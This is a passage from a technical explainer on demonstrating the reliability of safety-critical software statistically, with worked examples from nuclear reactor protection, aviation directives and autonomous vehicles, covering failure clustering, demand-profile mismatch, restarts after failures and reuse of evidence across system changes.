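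We cannot tell from these cases how often safety claims are wrong, because people remember the cases for their failures. Estimating that rate also requires counting the approved systems that had no such problem. Airworthiness directives could help with this estimate. According to *What are Airworthiness Directives?*, a page by the European aviation safety regulator EASA, a directive requires action on an aircraft when evidence shows that its safety may otherwise be compromised.

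Learmount's *Solar radiation and aircraft electronics* describes an emergency directive that affected much of the world's fleet of about 11,000 Airbus A320-series aircraft. The directive followed a JetBlue flight's sudden loss of height in October 2025, which injured several passengers. The suspected cause was solar radiation that corrupted data in a flight-control computer, and operators had to modify the control software to make it more resistant.

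To estimate the proportion of false claims from directives, an analyst would have to decide, for each approved type, whether the flaw behind a directive had made a catastrophe more likely than the approved limit. Counting directives would not be enough, because one aircraft type may receive many, and some directives correct problems that would never have caused an accident. A directive can also follow an event so rare that the original claim was still true.

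In a June 2025 talk, Strigini described safety claims as "so often wrong" and announced a future report on an analysis of airworthiness directives. The results do not appear to be public yet. Bishop and colleagues have said that claims that prove wrong seem usually not to be very dangerously wrong. If the analysis confirms this, it would support the use of backup claims. For now, the 90% confidence and 10% doubt in their examples are not based on a measured rate.

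### Does the prior decide the answer?

Since the evidence for P0 is weak, a critic could object that conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) mostly returns the confidence that the assessor put in. How true this is depends on how long the record is compared with the prediction period. The table uses the bound on future reliability from the previous section. Its last two columns show the effect of stating a P0 of 0.9 when the evidence supports only 0.6.

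| Length of the record compared with the future period | P0 needed for 95% reliability | Worst-case chance of failure with P0 = 0.9 | Worst-case chance of failure with P0 = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hundredth | 0.95 | 9.5% | 39% |
| Equal | 0.82 | 2.6% | 13% |
| 10 times as long | 0.29 | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| 100 times as long | 0.0004 | 0.04% | 0.2% |

The objection is correct for long predictions. When the future period is 100 times as long as the record, the required P0 is about the same as the claimed reliability, so the record contributes almost nothing. Even when the two periods are equal, nobody has shown that any of the methods above can reliably establish the required P0.

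Short predictions rest mainly on the operating record. If a system has already run without failure for 100 times the prediction period, the prediction needs hardly any prior confidence. The mistake about P0 still makes the worst-case chance of failure about five times higher, but that chance is only 0.2%.

A complete prior distribution would not remove this dependence, as Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 by searching through the gamma priors. CBI at least reduces the prior to one or two numbers that a regulator can question. It also lets an assessor with modest evidence make a claim, since a P0 of 0.3 is enough for 95% reliability over the next tenth of the period already completed. That period grows as the system continues to run without failure.

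## When tests are not independent or do not match real use

All the bounds so far assume that outcomes on successive demands are independent and that each kind of demand is as common in the tests as it will be in future use. Either assumption can fail without the other. For example, a simulator may produce every kind of demand at the right frequency but in long runs of similar cases, or a tester may choose each demand independently but using outdated frequencies. Strigini and Littlewood treat the two as separate problems in their guidelines, and IEC 61508 also lists them separately.

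### Why failures cluster

A fault usually affects a range of neighbouring inputs, such as all temperatures within a certain band while the pressure is falling. In *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, Bishop presents experimental and theoretical evidence for such continuous regions, which he calls "blob" defects. In a control system, each reading is close to the last, so the inputs trace a path. The fault causes repeated failures, but only while the path is inside the blob. If the inputs drift at random, the chance of failure falls as the time since the last failure grows.

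*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* lists other causes. A first failure can corrupt the program's memory and make the next one more likely. Conditions can also worsen for a while, as when an aircraft flies into turbulence or a car meets a sudden change on the road. Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi (2000), in *Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation*, complained that much of the literature did not seriously address dependence between failures, although such dependence could easily arise in practice.

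Clustered failures make a long failure-free run more likely for a given pfd. The pfd is an average over all demands, so if failures come in bursts, the gaps between bursts must be longer. A system with a pfd of 0.001 fails about once in 1,000 demands if its failures are independent. If they come in bursts of ten, there is about one burst in 10,000 demands, and a test of several thousand demands can easily fall between two bursts.

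### Klotz's model

Salako and Zhao represent this with a model that J. Klotz published in 1973, in which each outcome depends on the one before. It has two unknowns: the pfd, q, and the probability λ that the system fails again immediately after a failure. The overall chance of failure must stay at q on every demand, which determines the probability a of a failure immediately after a success:

a = q(1 − λ)/(1 − q).

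The first demand succeeds with probability 1 − q, and each later one succeeds with probability 1 − a, so the chance of n clean demands is

(1 − q)(1 − a)^(n−1).

If λ equals q, the outcomes are independent and the expression reduces to (1 − q)^n. If λ is larger, failures cluster in bursts that average 1/(1 − λ) failures each. The table applies the formula to the classical test of 4,603 demands, which a system with a pfd of 0.001 should have only a 1% chance of passing.

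| Probability of another failure after a failure (λ) | Average failures in a burst | Chance of 4,603 clean demands |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent) | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.63 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.95 |
| 1 | no end | 0.999 |

With bursts of ten, the test would need about 46,000 demands to be as strict as it appears. If λ is 1, the first outcome repeats forever, so lengthening the test doesn't help.

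### A stated doubt about independence

An assessor rarely knows λ, so Salako and Zhao let the assessor state one probability that failures cluster and another that they are more evenly spaced than they would be by chance. The remaining probability is assigned to independence. In their first paper, the assessor also gives a complete prior for the pfd, and they find the worst joint prior for q and λ that is consistent with these statements.

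That prior places the doubt about clustering on pfds worse than the required bound and sets λ = 1 there, which makes a bad system most likely to produce a clean record. It places the doubt about even spacing on pfds better than the bound and sets λ = 0 there, which makes a good system least likely to produce one.

Their example uses a bound of 1 in 10,000, the target for the hardwired backup to the software-based protection system at Sizewell B. Three assessors hold different beta priors, all with an average pfd of 1 in 10,000. Before testing, their confidence that the system meets the bound is 60%, 63% and 83%. Each has a 5% doubt in each direction about independence. In all three cases the worst-case confidence at first stays close to the figure for independent tests, then rises more slowly, reaches a peak and falls towards zero. For the assessor who starts at 63%, the formulas give these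 values:

| Failure-free demands | Confidence if tests are independent | Worst-case confidence with 5% doubt each way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 79% |
| 22,000 | 96% | 83% |
| 100,000 | 99.998% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 17% |

This assessor can reach at most about 83% confidence, so failure-free tests alone will never satisfy a regulator who requires 95%. Confidence falls because even a good system with a small pfd becomes unlikely to survive a million demands, while a bad system with λ = 1 is still almost certain to survive them. Salako and Zhao prove that confidence falls to zero whenever the assessor has any doubt about clustering and uses a continuous prior of this kind.

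Salako and Zhao describe ordinary mistakes that have the same effect as perfect clustering. The tests may all be easy for the software, or the program that checks the results may miss failures. In both cases, more successes of the same kind add no evidence that the system is good.

Doubt about whether failures are evenly spaced has practically no effect when the record contains no failures. If a failure can never immediately follow another failure, the chance of failure after a success rises only from q, the pfd, to q/(1 − q). For a pfd of 0.0001, that chance is 0.00010001.

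The fall in confidence about the pfd does not necessarily apply to predictions of survival. In the model, a system with λ = 1 that succeeds once will never fail again, even if its pfd is above the bound. After the first demand, the probability of a failure-free record depends only on a, as does the probability of future survival. The earlier bound based on the probability of fault-freeness therefore still holds for any λ, with n − 1 past demands in place of n, provided that future demands continue the same sequence. If the tests were too easy, real use starts a new sequence, and the run of successes may end there. Salako and Zhao leave the comparison between the two kinds of claim to future work.

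### When assuming independence does little harm

The second paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, replaces the complete prior with a partial one. The assessor states a probability that the pfd is at or below an engineering goal, along with the same doubts about independence.

The result depends heavily on whether the goal is a small pfd or a pfd of zero. A fault-free system is certain to pass any number of tests, so a long clean record cannot make it less plausible than a bad system with perfect clustering. With a probability P0 of fault-freeness, a required bound b and a doubt d about clustering, worst-case confidence rises with testing towards

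P0 / (P0 + (1 − b)d).

In the paper's reactor example, P0 is 0.7 and b is 1 in 10,000. By this formula, the assessor can reach 95% confidence only if the doubt about clustering is below 3.7%, and 99% only if it is below 0.71%.

Below these limits, doubt about independence has little effect on the bound. After 100,000 failure-free demands, independent tests support a 99% bound of 0.000037 on the pfd. A 0.35% doubt about independence raises the bound to about 0.000044. At 0.8%, just past the limit, the bound jumps to about 0.12, and further testing does not lower it.

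Suppose instead that the 70% confidence is in a pfd of at most 1 in 100,000, with zero probability that the system is fault-free. Independent tests then support a 99% bound of 0.000047, but the paper reports that a doubt of 0.35% raises the bound to 0.1, more than 2,000 times higher. A system with a pfd of exactly 1 in 100,000 has only a 37% chance of surviving the 100,000 demands, whereas a bad system with perfect clustering survives almost every time. A doubt that hardly matters for a simple protection device can therefore ruin the claim for a system that is certain to have faults.

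Assuming independence is also less risky when tests are short. The worst-case results with and without this assumption are close at first and diverge only as the number of failure-free tests grows. They stay close for longer when the assessor starts with more confidence in the system.

A few failures can even help, because a record with both successes and failures rules out λ = 1. A perfectly clustered system would have produced only one or the other. In an example about autonomous vehicles, the required bound is one fatal event in 100 million miles. The assessor is certain that the true rate is at least 10^-15 per mile, so one failure does not destroy all confidence in the system, as it would if the belief were that the system had no faults. After some failures, a long enough run of successes brings confidence close to 100%, which a record without failures cannot do. Each failure still greatly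 increases the driving required. And if the doubt about clustering is at least as large as the confidence in the engineering goal, isolated failures permanently reduce worst-case confidence to zero.

Klotz's model assumes that only the last outcome affects the next one and that the strength of this dependence never changes. So it cannot represent a vehicle that fails mainly in winter, or software that changes during the recorded operation. An assessor who doubts the model can repeat the analysis with a more general one, but would have to justify more beliefs.

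### When the mix of demands changes

Independent tests can still mislead if some kinds of demand are more common in use than in testing. Bishop and Povyakalo derive a classical confidence bound for this case. They divide demands into classes, such as plant incidents of different types that require a reactor shutdown. Class i receives ni tests and makes up a proportion pi of real demands. The system has an unknown probability qi of failing on a demand of that class, so its overall pfd is the sum of pi qi over all classes.

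The chance that all the tests succeed is the product of the terms (1 − qi)^ni, which is at most e^(−Σ ni qi). For confidence C, the analysis considers every combination of class pfds that would have at least a probability 1 − C of passing. All of these satisfy

Σ ni qi ≤ ln(1/(1 − C)).

This limit works like a budget. Raising qi by a small amount uses up ni units of the budget and adds pi units to the overall pfd. The worst case therefore spends the whole budget on the class with the highest ratio of pi to ni, and the bound is

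pfd ≤ max(pi/ni) × ln(1/(1 − C)).

If the tests match real use, each class's share of real demands divided by its number of tests is 1/N, where N is the total number of tests, and the formula gives the usual classical result. Otherwise, the bound is S times as large, where S is the largest ratio of a class's share of real demands to its share of the tests.

Bishop and Povyakalo work through an example with 3,000 failure-free tests in five classes and 95% confidence. After the tests, class 3 turns out to be far more common than expected and class 5 less common. The last column shows the bound each class would give on its own, and the highest of these is the bound for the system.

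| Class | Tests | Share of tests | Share of real demands | Bound from this class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 0.0010 |
| 2 | 540 | 18% | 18% | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 0.0509 |
| 4 | 720 | 24% | 24% | 0.0010 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50% | 40% | 0.0008 |

The bound rises from about 0.001 to 0.051, so S is 51, and the 3,000 tests provide only as much evidence as about 59 tests with the right mix. An exact calculation gives 0.040. A system that failed on 39% of class 3 demands would still have a 5% chance of passing all six tests, and 39% of 10.2% is 0.040. The short formula is conservative, especially when the worst class has few tests. An earlier formula by Wolfgang Ehrenberger, which adds up contributions from all the classes, gives a much lower figure in this example and is therefore unsafe.

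The remedy is to run extra tests on the rare classes, which Bishop and Povyakalo call padding. If a class's share of real demands could be higher than expected by Δp, N × Δp extra tests on that class are enough to keep the original bound valid despite that increase. In the example, with 3,000 original tests, an uncertainty of 10 percentage points calls for 300 extra tests. If only class 3 receives them, the worst-case bound is about 0.0023, because another class's share could grow instead. If every class receives 300, for a total of 4,500 tests, the original bound of 0.001 holds for any change of up to 10 points.

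Padding takes fewer extra tests when the uncertain classes are very rare. Bishop and Povyakalo suggest setting a minimum number of tests for every class. With 50 very rare classes and a minimum of five tests each, this adds at most 250 tests to the roughly 4,600 in the main test. The bound still holds as long as none of those classes makes up more than about 0.1% of real demands.

If the assessor knows only that no class exceeds a share pmax of demands, every class needs pmax × ln(1/(1 − C)) / b tests to support a target b at confidence C. With five classes, none above 60% of demands, a target of 0.001 at 95% confidence requires about 9,000 tests in total, three times as many as when the mix is known.

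If a class has no tests, the system could fail on every demand of that class and still pass, so the class adds its full share of real demands to the bound. If 1% of real demands are of a kind that the testers never included, no number of other tests can support a claim that the pfd is below 0.01. The method also assumes that the tests within each class are typical of that class. If all the tests in a "pedestrian crossing" class took place in daylight, they provide little evidence about crossings at night.

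### When the log omits the type of failure

An operating record can also mislead by leaving out details. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a safety monitor that either allows a vehicle's planned action or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily (a false positive) or by allowing a dangerous action (a false negative). A detailed log records which kind of failure occurred, while a coarse one records only that the monitor failed. Salako and Muhammad calculate the worst-case confidence for both logs in hypothetical scenarios.

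The assessor starts with 90% confidence that the total failure probability is at most 1.09 × 10^-10 per decision, and is certain that each type of failure has a probability of at least 10^-15. The assessor wants to reach 95% confidence in a slightly weaker bound. As long as the monitor has never failed, the two logs give the same result, since there are no failures to classify.

The coarse and detailed logs give different results after a single failure. Suppose the monitor makes 900 billion correct decisions, enough for 95% confidence in a bound just above the original target, and then fails once. Restoring 95% confidence takes about 9 billion further correct decisions with the coarse log and about 10 trillion, roughly a thousand times as many, with the detailed log.

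More information makes the assessor more cautious here because the prior doesn't specify how a good monitor's failures divide between the two types. If the log records a false positive, the worst case is that a good monitor would almost never make one, so this failure is strong evidence that the monitor is not good. The coarse log doesn't record the type of failure, so it can't provide this evidence. If the assessor has set a minimum only for the total failure probability, one type could be impossible for a good monitor. A single failure of known type then reduces worst-case confidence to zero, and later successes cannot raise it.

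The size of the difference does not depend very strongly on the assumed minimum of 10^-15. With a minimum of 10^-12 for each type, the same calculation still requires almost 6 trillion further correct decisions. The targets are illustrative, and Salako and Muhammad do not translate them into accidents per mile.

A worst-case result from a coarse log can therefore be too optimistic. When the failure types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the analysis for every possible combination of types and keeping the lowest result. For two failures, the combinations are two false positives, two false negatives, or one of each.

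Better logs can be hard to obtain. If the monitor makes the vehicle brake, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so analysts have to simulate it. The study treats the resulting labels as correct, although the simulation may be wrong.

### Which doubts a longer test can overcome

Suppose an assessor is 70% confident that a system has no faults and needs 99% confidence that its pfd is at most 1 in 1,000. To make the effects of the doubts easier to compare, the table applies the methods above to this one system, one doubt at a time.

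| Doubt | Failure-free demands required |
|---|---|
| None | 3,746 |
| 0.35% doubt about independence, with no limit on clustering | About 4,400 |
| 5% doubt about independence, with bursts of ten failures on average at most | About 19,500 |
| 5% doubt about independence, with no limit on clustering | Unattainable: confidence stays below 94% |
| One kind of demand makes up 3% of real use but 1% of the tests | 3,746, plus about 75 more of that kind |
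| One kind of demand makes up 1% of real use and none of the tests | Unattainable: confidence stays at 70% |
| The log would not show the type of a failure | 3,746 |

A wrong mix of demands is the easiest problem to correct, provided that the testers know which kinds of demand exist. Doubt about independence is harder to deal with, and its effect depends on whether the assessor can limit how much failures cluster. With a 5% doubt, the claim is unattainable without such a limit, but a limit of ten failures per burst makes it attainable with a test about five times as long.

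The assessor cannot get such a limit from the test record, because a clean run contains no bursts to measure. It has to come from elsewhere, such as a design that clears the software's memory after every demand, or a simulator that generates each demand independently. Inserting known faults can show whether the checking program detects failures. If independence is doubtful, this work may add more confidence than another 100,000 clean demands.

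## What happens after a failure or a change to the system

Critical systems rarely keep an unbroken record, because a test may end in a failure that the developers then correct, or the owner may install a newer version of the software. The demands handled before the change are evidence about a slightly different system. Discarding them can remove evidence of failures, even though it looks cautious.

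### Restarting an interrupted test

In the reactor case that Littlewood and Wright studied, the protection system had to handle about 4,600 simulated demands without a failure. The regulator would not accept software with a known fault, so after any failure the developers would have to fix the fault and retest the system. The regulator proposed treating the corrected software as new and giving it the same test. It considered this conservative because successes before the failure earned no credit.

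Restarting the count after a correction ignores the earlier failure. Suppose the system fails on its first demand and, after a correction, handles 4,602 demands without another failure. If the correction made no real difference to the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the full record is one failure in 4,603 demands. Under a uniform prior, that supports only 94% confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000, instead of the intended 99%. Repeated restarts also give a poor system many chances to pass by luck. A system with a pfd of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 1% chance of passing any one 4,602-demand test, but a 63% chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts.

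Littlewood and Wright's stopping rule keeps one running total of all demands and failures. After j failures in N demands, a uniform prior gives a posterior density proportional to

q^j (1 − q)^(N−j).

Testing ends when N is large enough for this posterior to meet the requirement. For 99% confidence in a bound of 1 in 1,000, the required total is 4,602 demands with no failures, 6,635 with one, 8,402 with two and 10,041 with three. If the first failure comes on demand 1,000, the corrected system must therefore handle another 5,635 demands without failing.

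If the failure comes late, this version of the rule makes the second test shorter than the first. Littlewood and Wright prefer a requirement about future survival, which never makes the second test shorter. Under the uniform prior, the average pfd after j failures in N demands is (j + 1)/(N + 2). A first failure doubles this average, and the total number of demands must roughly double to bring it back down.

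Requiring a 99% chance of surviving the next 46 demands also takes 4,602 failure-free demands at the start, so it can be compared with the other kind of requirement. One failure then raises the total to 9,229 demands.

| Demand on which the first failure occurs | Restart the same test | Rule for a 99% bound of 1 in 1,000 | Rule for a 99% chance of surviving 46 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,602 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
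| 1,000 | 4,602 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602 | 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

The last three columns show how many further demands the corrected system must handle without failure. Littlewood and Wright prove that a failed test always leads to a longer test when the requirement is to survive more than one future demand.

The totals depend on the number of failures, not on when they occur. This helps testers who run the demands in batches, for example all the pipe breaks first. They cannot stop at the first failure, because it might not have come first in a random order, but they can finish the planned test and then look up the new total.

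The rule assumes that correcting a fault leaves the pfd unchanged, because the fault may have contributed very little to it. The rule does not cover the possibility that a bad repair could introduce a much worse fault. That possibility was the regulator's original reason for treating the software as new. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge this gap and leave it open, so an assessor who uses the rule still needs separate evidence that the repair did no harm.

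### The cost of a failure under a partial prior

Salako and Muhammad calculated how these totals change when the assessor states only part of the uniform prior. As before, the assessor keeps only the probabilities this prior gives to three intervals, divided at 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000, and the requirement is a 99% chance of surviving 46 more demands.

| Failures in the record | Total demands, uniform prior | Total demands, worst case |
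|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

The published worst-case total for one failure, 52,320, appears to be too low. Salako and Muhammad's general solution requires trying the probability of the middle interval at both ends. The published figure matches the result for the lower end. At the upper end, 1 in 10,000, one failure in 52,320 demands gives a worst-case survival probability of about 0.9891, below the exact target of 0.9901. Meeting the target there takes about 61,100 demands. The totals for no failures and for two failures are consistent with the general solution.

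With a different choice of intervals, no further operation would be enough. As explained earlier, the worst case puts the lowest interval's probability at a pfd of zero, and a failure eliminates it. The best remaining systems are then those in the second interval, and after a long failure-free run the worst case puts them at its upper end, y2. The guaranteed chance of surviving m demands can therefore never exceed

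(1 − y2)^m.

For a 99% chance over 46 demands, y2 has to be below about 1 in 4,600. If the assessor had drawn the second boundary at 1 in 1,000, the guarantee after a failure could not exceed 0.955, even after a billion successes. To reach 99%, the assessor would need to justify a probability that the pfd lies in some smaller but non-zero range. It is better to do this before testing, because a belief is hard to defend if it was added after a failure to rescue the claim.

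### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

A corrected program is one example of a new version that its developers believe is an improvement. Several industries have rules based on such beliefs. French railway law requires safety after a change to be "at least equivalent" to what it was before, and the US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval process for medical devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Littlewood and colleagues observe that nobody had worked out what such a belief implies for a reliability assessment.

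If the new system is certain to be more reliable than the old one, the old system's distribution is the worst-case prior for it before testing. But that prior becomes optimistic once the new system has handled some demands without failure, as the earlier example of a replaced product showed.

In that example, the improvement reduced a bad system's pfd from 0.01 to 0.001. A run of 1,000 failure-free demands practically rules out a pfd of 0.01 but not one of 0.001, so the improvement makes a bad system safer but also harder to detect.

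The error from using the old system's pfd distribution as the prior for the new system grows with longer tests. Littlewood and colleagues calculate worst-case results for an old system whose pfd has a beta distribution with an average of about 0.001. After 100,000 failure-free demands on the new system, the worst-case average pfd is 0.000026, about three times the 0.0000089 that this prior gives.

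In practice the improvement is not certain. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that the old system's pfd is at most 0.001, and 90% confident that the new system is no worse than the old one. If both beliefs are true, the new system's pfd is also at most 0.001. In the worst case the two doubts do not overlap, so they add up to 11% and leave 89% confidence in this bound. The calculation is the same as for a single system with a doubt of 0.11. The worst-case average pfd is 0.11 before testing, 0.0051 after ten failure-free demands and 0.00104 after 1,000.

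This average never falls below 0.001, because the old system might only just meet its bound and the new one might be no better. To get a lower figure, the assessor must state that the old system may be much better than the bound. For example, if the old system has a 95% probability of being fault-free and the assessor has the same 90% confidence in the replacement, the new system has a probability of at least 0.85 of being fault-free. The worst-case average then falls to 0.0000061 after 10,000 failure-free demands.

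The confidence in improvement also needs evidence. Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious figure, since programmers who correct faults succeed more often than they make matters worse. In the example without fault-freeness, this still gives a worst-case average of about 0.0013 after 1,000 demands. They also warn that a more reliable component can make a system less reliable if the component's specification does not match what the system needs.

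### Counting the old record directly

In these examples, the old system's record matters only through the assessor's beliefs about its pfd. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) include the failure-free demands of both systems in the calculation. They consider IEC 61508 too strict in accepting past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Small changes occasionally ruin reliability but usually don't, so the old record keeps some relevance.

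The method uses a joint prior for the two unknown pfds, qA before the change and qB after it. The chance of nA failure-free demands before the change and nB after it is

(1 − qA)^nA × (1 − qB)^nB.

The assessor states a probability θ that each pfd meets a strict engineering goal and a confidence φ that qB is no greater than qA. The same mathematics applies when the system stays the same but its environment changes.

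In one of their examples, a company has tested an autonomous vehicle in one city and wants to use it in another. The goal is at most one fatal event in 10 billion miles, and the company is 90% confident that the vehicle meets it in each city. The company needs to be 95% confident that the rate of fatal events in the second city is at most one in 100 million miles. Without any evidence from the first city, the vehicle would have to drive 75.5 million miles in the second without a fatal event. The table gives the results of their formula when the company is also 95% confident that the second city is no more dangerous than the first.

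| Miles without a fatal event in the first city | Miles required in the second city |
|---|---|
| 1 | 81 million |
| 75.5 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 1 billion | 21 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

A good record in the first city can thus increase the driving required in the second. The worst-case prior explains why. It gives an 85% probability to the vehicle just meeting the goal in both cities, and 5% to each of three other cases:

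- The vehicle fails on every mile in the first city but meets the goal in the second.
- The vehicle's rate is just above the required bound in both cities.
- The vehicle is almost perfect in the first city, but its rate is just above the bound in the second.

The first mile without a fatal event rules out the possibility that the vehicle always fails in the first city. That possibility had counted towards confidence in the second city, so this confidence falls from 90% to 89.5%. As miles without a fatal event accumulate, it becomes less likely that the vehicle misses the bound in both cities, and confidence starts to rise.

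After 460 million miles, a different effect dominates. A vehicle that only just meets the goal has a 37% chance of completing 10 billion miles without a fatal event, while an almost perfect one is nearly certain to. A record without fatal events therefore shifts probability towards the case in which the vehicle is almost perfect in the first city and unsafe in the second. The company has stated nothing that rules out this combination or makes it less likely when the first city's record is excellent.

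The old record also helps only if confidence in the improvement, φ, is high, above about 91% in this example. If φ were only 80%, the company would need at least 87 million miles in the second city, more than it would need without the first city's record.

Salako and colleagues also examine more detailed beliefs. The assessor might be able to state how probable it is that the old system meets a given bound and the new one is no worse, or that φ is the same within each of three ranges of the old pfd. These beliefs can reduce the new testing required, but in every version a long enough old record increases it again. Salako and colleagues warn assessors to choose the form of belief that the evidence supports, not the one that gives the best result.

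Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the basic form of this argument to a vehicle that drives in one city in winter and then in summer. The unit of evidence is a driving scenario, and the probability of failure per scenario must be at most 1 in 1,000. For each season, they are 80% confident that it is at most 1 in 10,000. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and they use this difference to justify 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter. They report that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

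Their confidence figures seem too high for a worst case. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, they report that 1,000 winter scenarios raise confidence from 0.844 to 0.899. With the same beliefs, Salako and colleagues' formula gives 0.827 without the winter record and 0.847 with it. This gain is equivalent to about 160 summer scenarios, so the equivalence they report between winter and summer scenarios is roughly right. By the same formula, the benefit of the winter record peaks at about 2,200 winter scenarios, where it is equivalent to about 260 summer scenarios, and then declines.

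### Improvement however good the old system was

*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) removes the decline with a stronger assumption, which it calls unconditional improvement. The assessor has the same confidence φ that the new system is no worse than the old one, whatever the old system's pfd turns out to be, even if the old system was almost perfect.

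Only some changes justify this assumption. Suppose engineers add an independent safety monitor that can stop a vehicle but cannot prevent the original system from doing so. The new system then fails dangerously only on demands where the old system would have failed too. This holds whatever the old system's pfd, unless the design or its analysis contains an error, and 1 − φ represents the chance of such an error.

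An assessor can have 95% confidence in improvement both when a monitor is added and when the product is replaced by one built from scratch using a better development process. If the old product has an excellent record, the assessor can justify keeping that confidence only for the added monitor. Experience may show that the better process usually produces better products, but if the old product proves to be exceptionally good, the new one is less likely to match it.

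Under unconditional improvement, the guaranteed confidence in the new system approaches a limit as the old failure-free record grows. With ε as the engineering goal and p as the required bound, the limit is

φ(1 − ε)^nB / [φ(1 − ε)^nB + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^nB].

This is the formula for assessing the new system alone, with φ in place of θ. The old system's record can therefore only raise the starting confidence from θ to φ, however long that system has run, and it adds nothing unless φ is greater than θ. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues expect cases where it adds nothing to be common for machine-learning systems, which often miss their reliability goals, whereas an extra safety channel rarely makes a system less safe.

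In the vehicle example, with θ = 0.9 and φ = 0.95, an unlimited old record is worth 75.5 million new miles. It reduces the new driving required for 99% confidence from 242 million miles to 167 million. If only 95% confidence is required, the old record provides it before the new system has driven at all. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that, in theory, a regulator could then allow the new version to operate without further road testing. That decision would depend entirely on the claim that no more than one such change in twenty does harm, which would need support from the history of similar changes.

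The 2022 paper derives only the limit for a very long record from before the change, and leaves the full solution for shorter records to future work. It also covers only a single change, whereas an autonomous vehicle may receive many updates. Some updates aim to improve performance instead of safety, so there may be no reason to believe that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results for vehicle software to the periods between significant updates, unless the assessor uses a model that accounts for the change.

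## Nuclear reactor protection systems

Failure-free testing suits a reactor protection system much better than it suits a vehicle. The system rarely has to act, so a test can include more demands than the system will meet in its working life. Engineers can also list the plant faults that would require a shutdown and calculate how measurements such as temperature, pressure and coolant flow would change in each case. A simulator can then feed those readings to the system.

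The probability of failure on demand (pfd) required of each system is moderate because several systems provide protection. At the Sizewell B reactor in Suffolk, the required pfd for the whole protection system was 1 in 10 million. The designers typically divided this between a primary system with a pfd of 1 in 1,000 and a secondary system with a pfd of 1 in 10,000. Demonstrating 1 in 10 million directly, with 99% confidence, would take about 46 million failure-free demands, or 88 years at one a minute. Demonstrating 1 in 10,000 would take about 46,000 demands, or 32 days. But dividing the requirement assumes that the two systems do not tend to fail on the same demands.

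### The two parts of a British safety case

In 1991, Britain's nuclear inspectorate wanted evidence of excellent production, independent assessment of the design and comprehensive testing before it would let Sizewell B use its protection software, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, *Sizewell B*). The present regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), still follows this approach. Its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), describes a safety case with two parts, or "legs".

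One leg is production excellence. The developers show that they followed suitable standards, managed quality properly and tested every function. If an assessment finds weaknesses in their process, they must do extra work to compensate. The other leg consists of independent confidence-building measures, in which a team independent of the supplier examines the finished software. The team may analyse the source code, check how the developers worked, and run or review statistical testing, the nuclear industry's term for operational testing. If the team finds many faults, they must be corrected, and the plant operator must also re-examine the whole production process for similar errors and repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence.

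ONR highly recommends statistical testing but does not let it replace the other evidence. Testers must select demands in proportion to their frequency and start every test with the system in the same state, to avoid the mismatched profiles and dependent demands discussed earlier. ONR considers 1 in 10,000 the lowest pfd that anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques. It states that, by the classical calculation, 99% confidence in that figure requires about 46,000 tests without a failure.

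### Statistical testing in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) and recommends techniques for developing and checking software at each level, with more demanding techniques at higher levels. One of the validation techniques is black-box testing, which compares a system's outputs with the correct ones without examining its code. In a talk for the energy company EDF, Kuball (2024) describes statistical testing as one of two types of black-box testing that can build confidence.

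Statistical testing is one of many techniques in the standard, and a safety integrity level (SIL) mainly describes how carefully engineers developed the system. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses the levels to decide what evidence to expect for each class of nuclear system. Class 1 systems are the most important to safety.

| Class of system | pfd that ONR initially accepts | Lowest pfd it allows with stronger evidence | Techniques it initially expects |
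|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | SIL 4 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | SIL 2 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | SIL 1 |

### Sizewell B and the European Pressurised Reactor

Sizewell B's primary protection system runs about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it also tests its own hardware and manages its spare equipment. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, recall that the system was too complex for anyone to plausibly claim its software was fault-free, so its target probability of failure on demand was 1 in 1,000. Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system*, describe a test programme planned for the second half of 1992, which would use a representative set of the equipment and a test rig developed by Rolls-Royce and Associates. For 99% confidence in the target, the system would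 have to complete 4,603 tests without a failure.

The European Pressurised Reactor (EPR), which EDF is building at Hinkley Point C in Somerset, has a much stronger published claim. Zhao and colleagues cite a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in a billion for the combined control and instrumentation safety systems of the British design. No feasible test could directly demonstrate so low a probability, so the claim depends on combining claims about separate systems.

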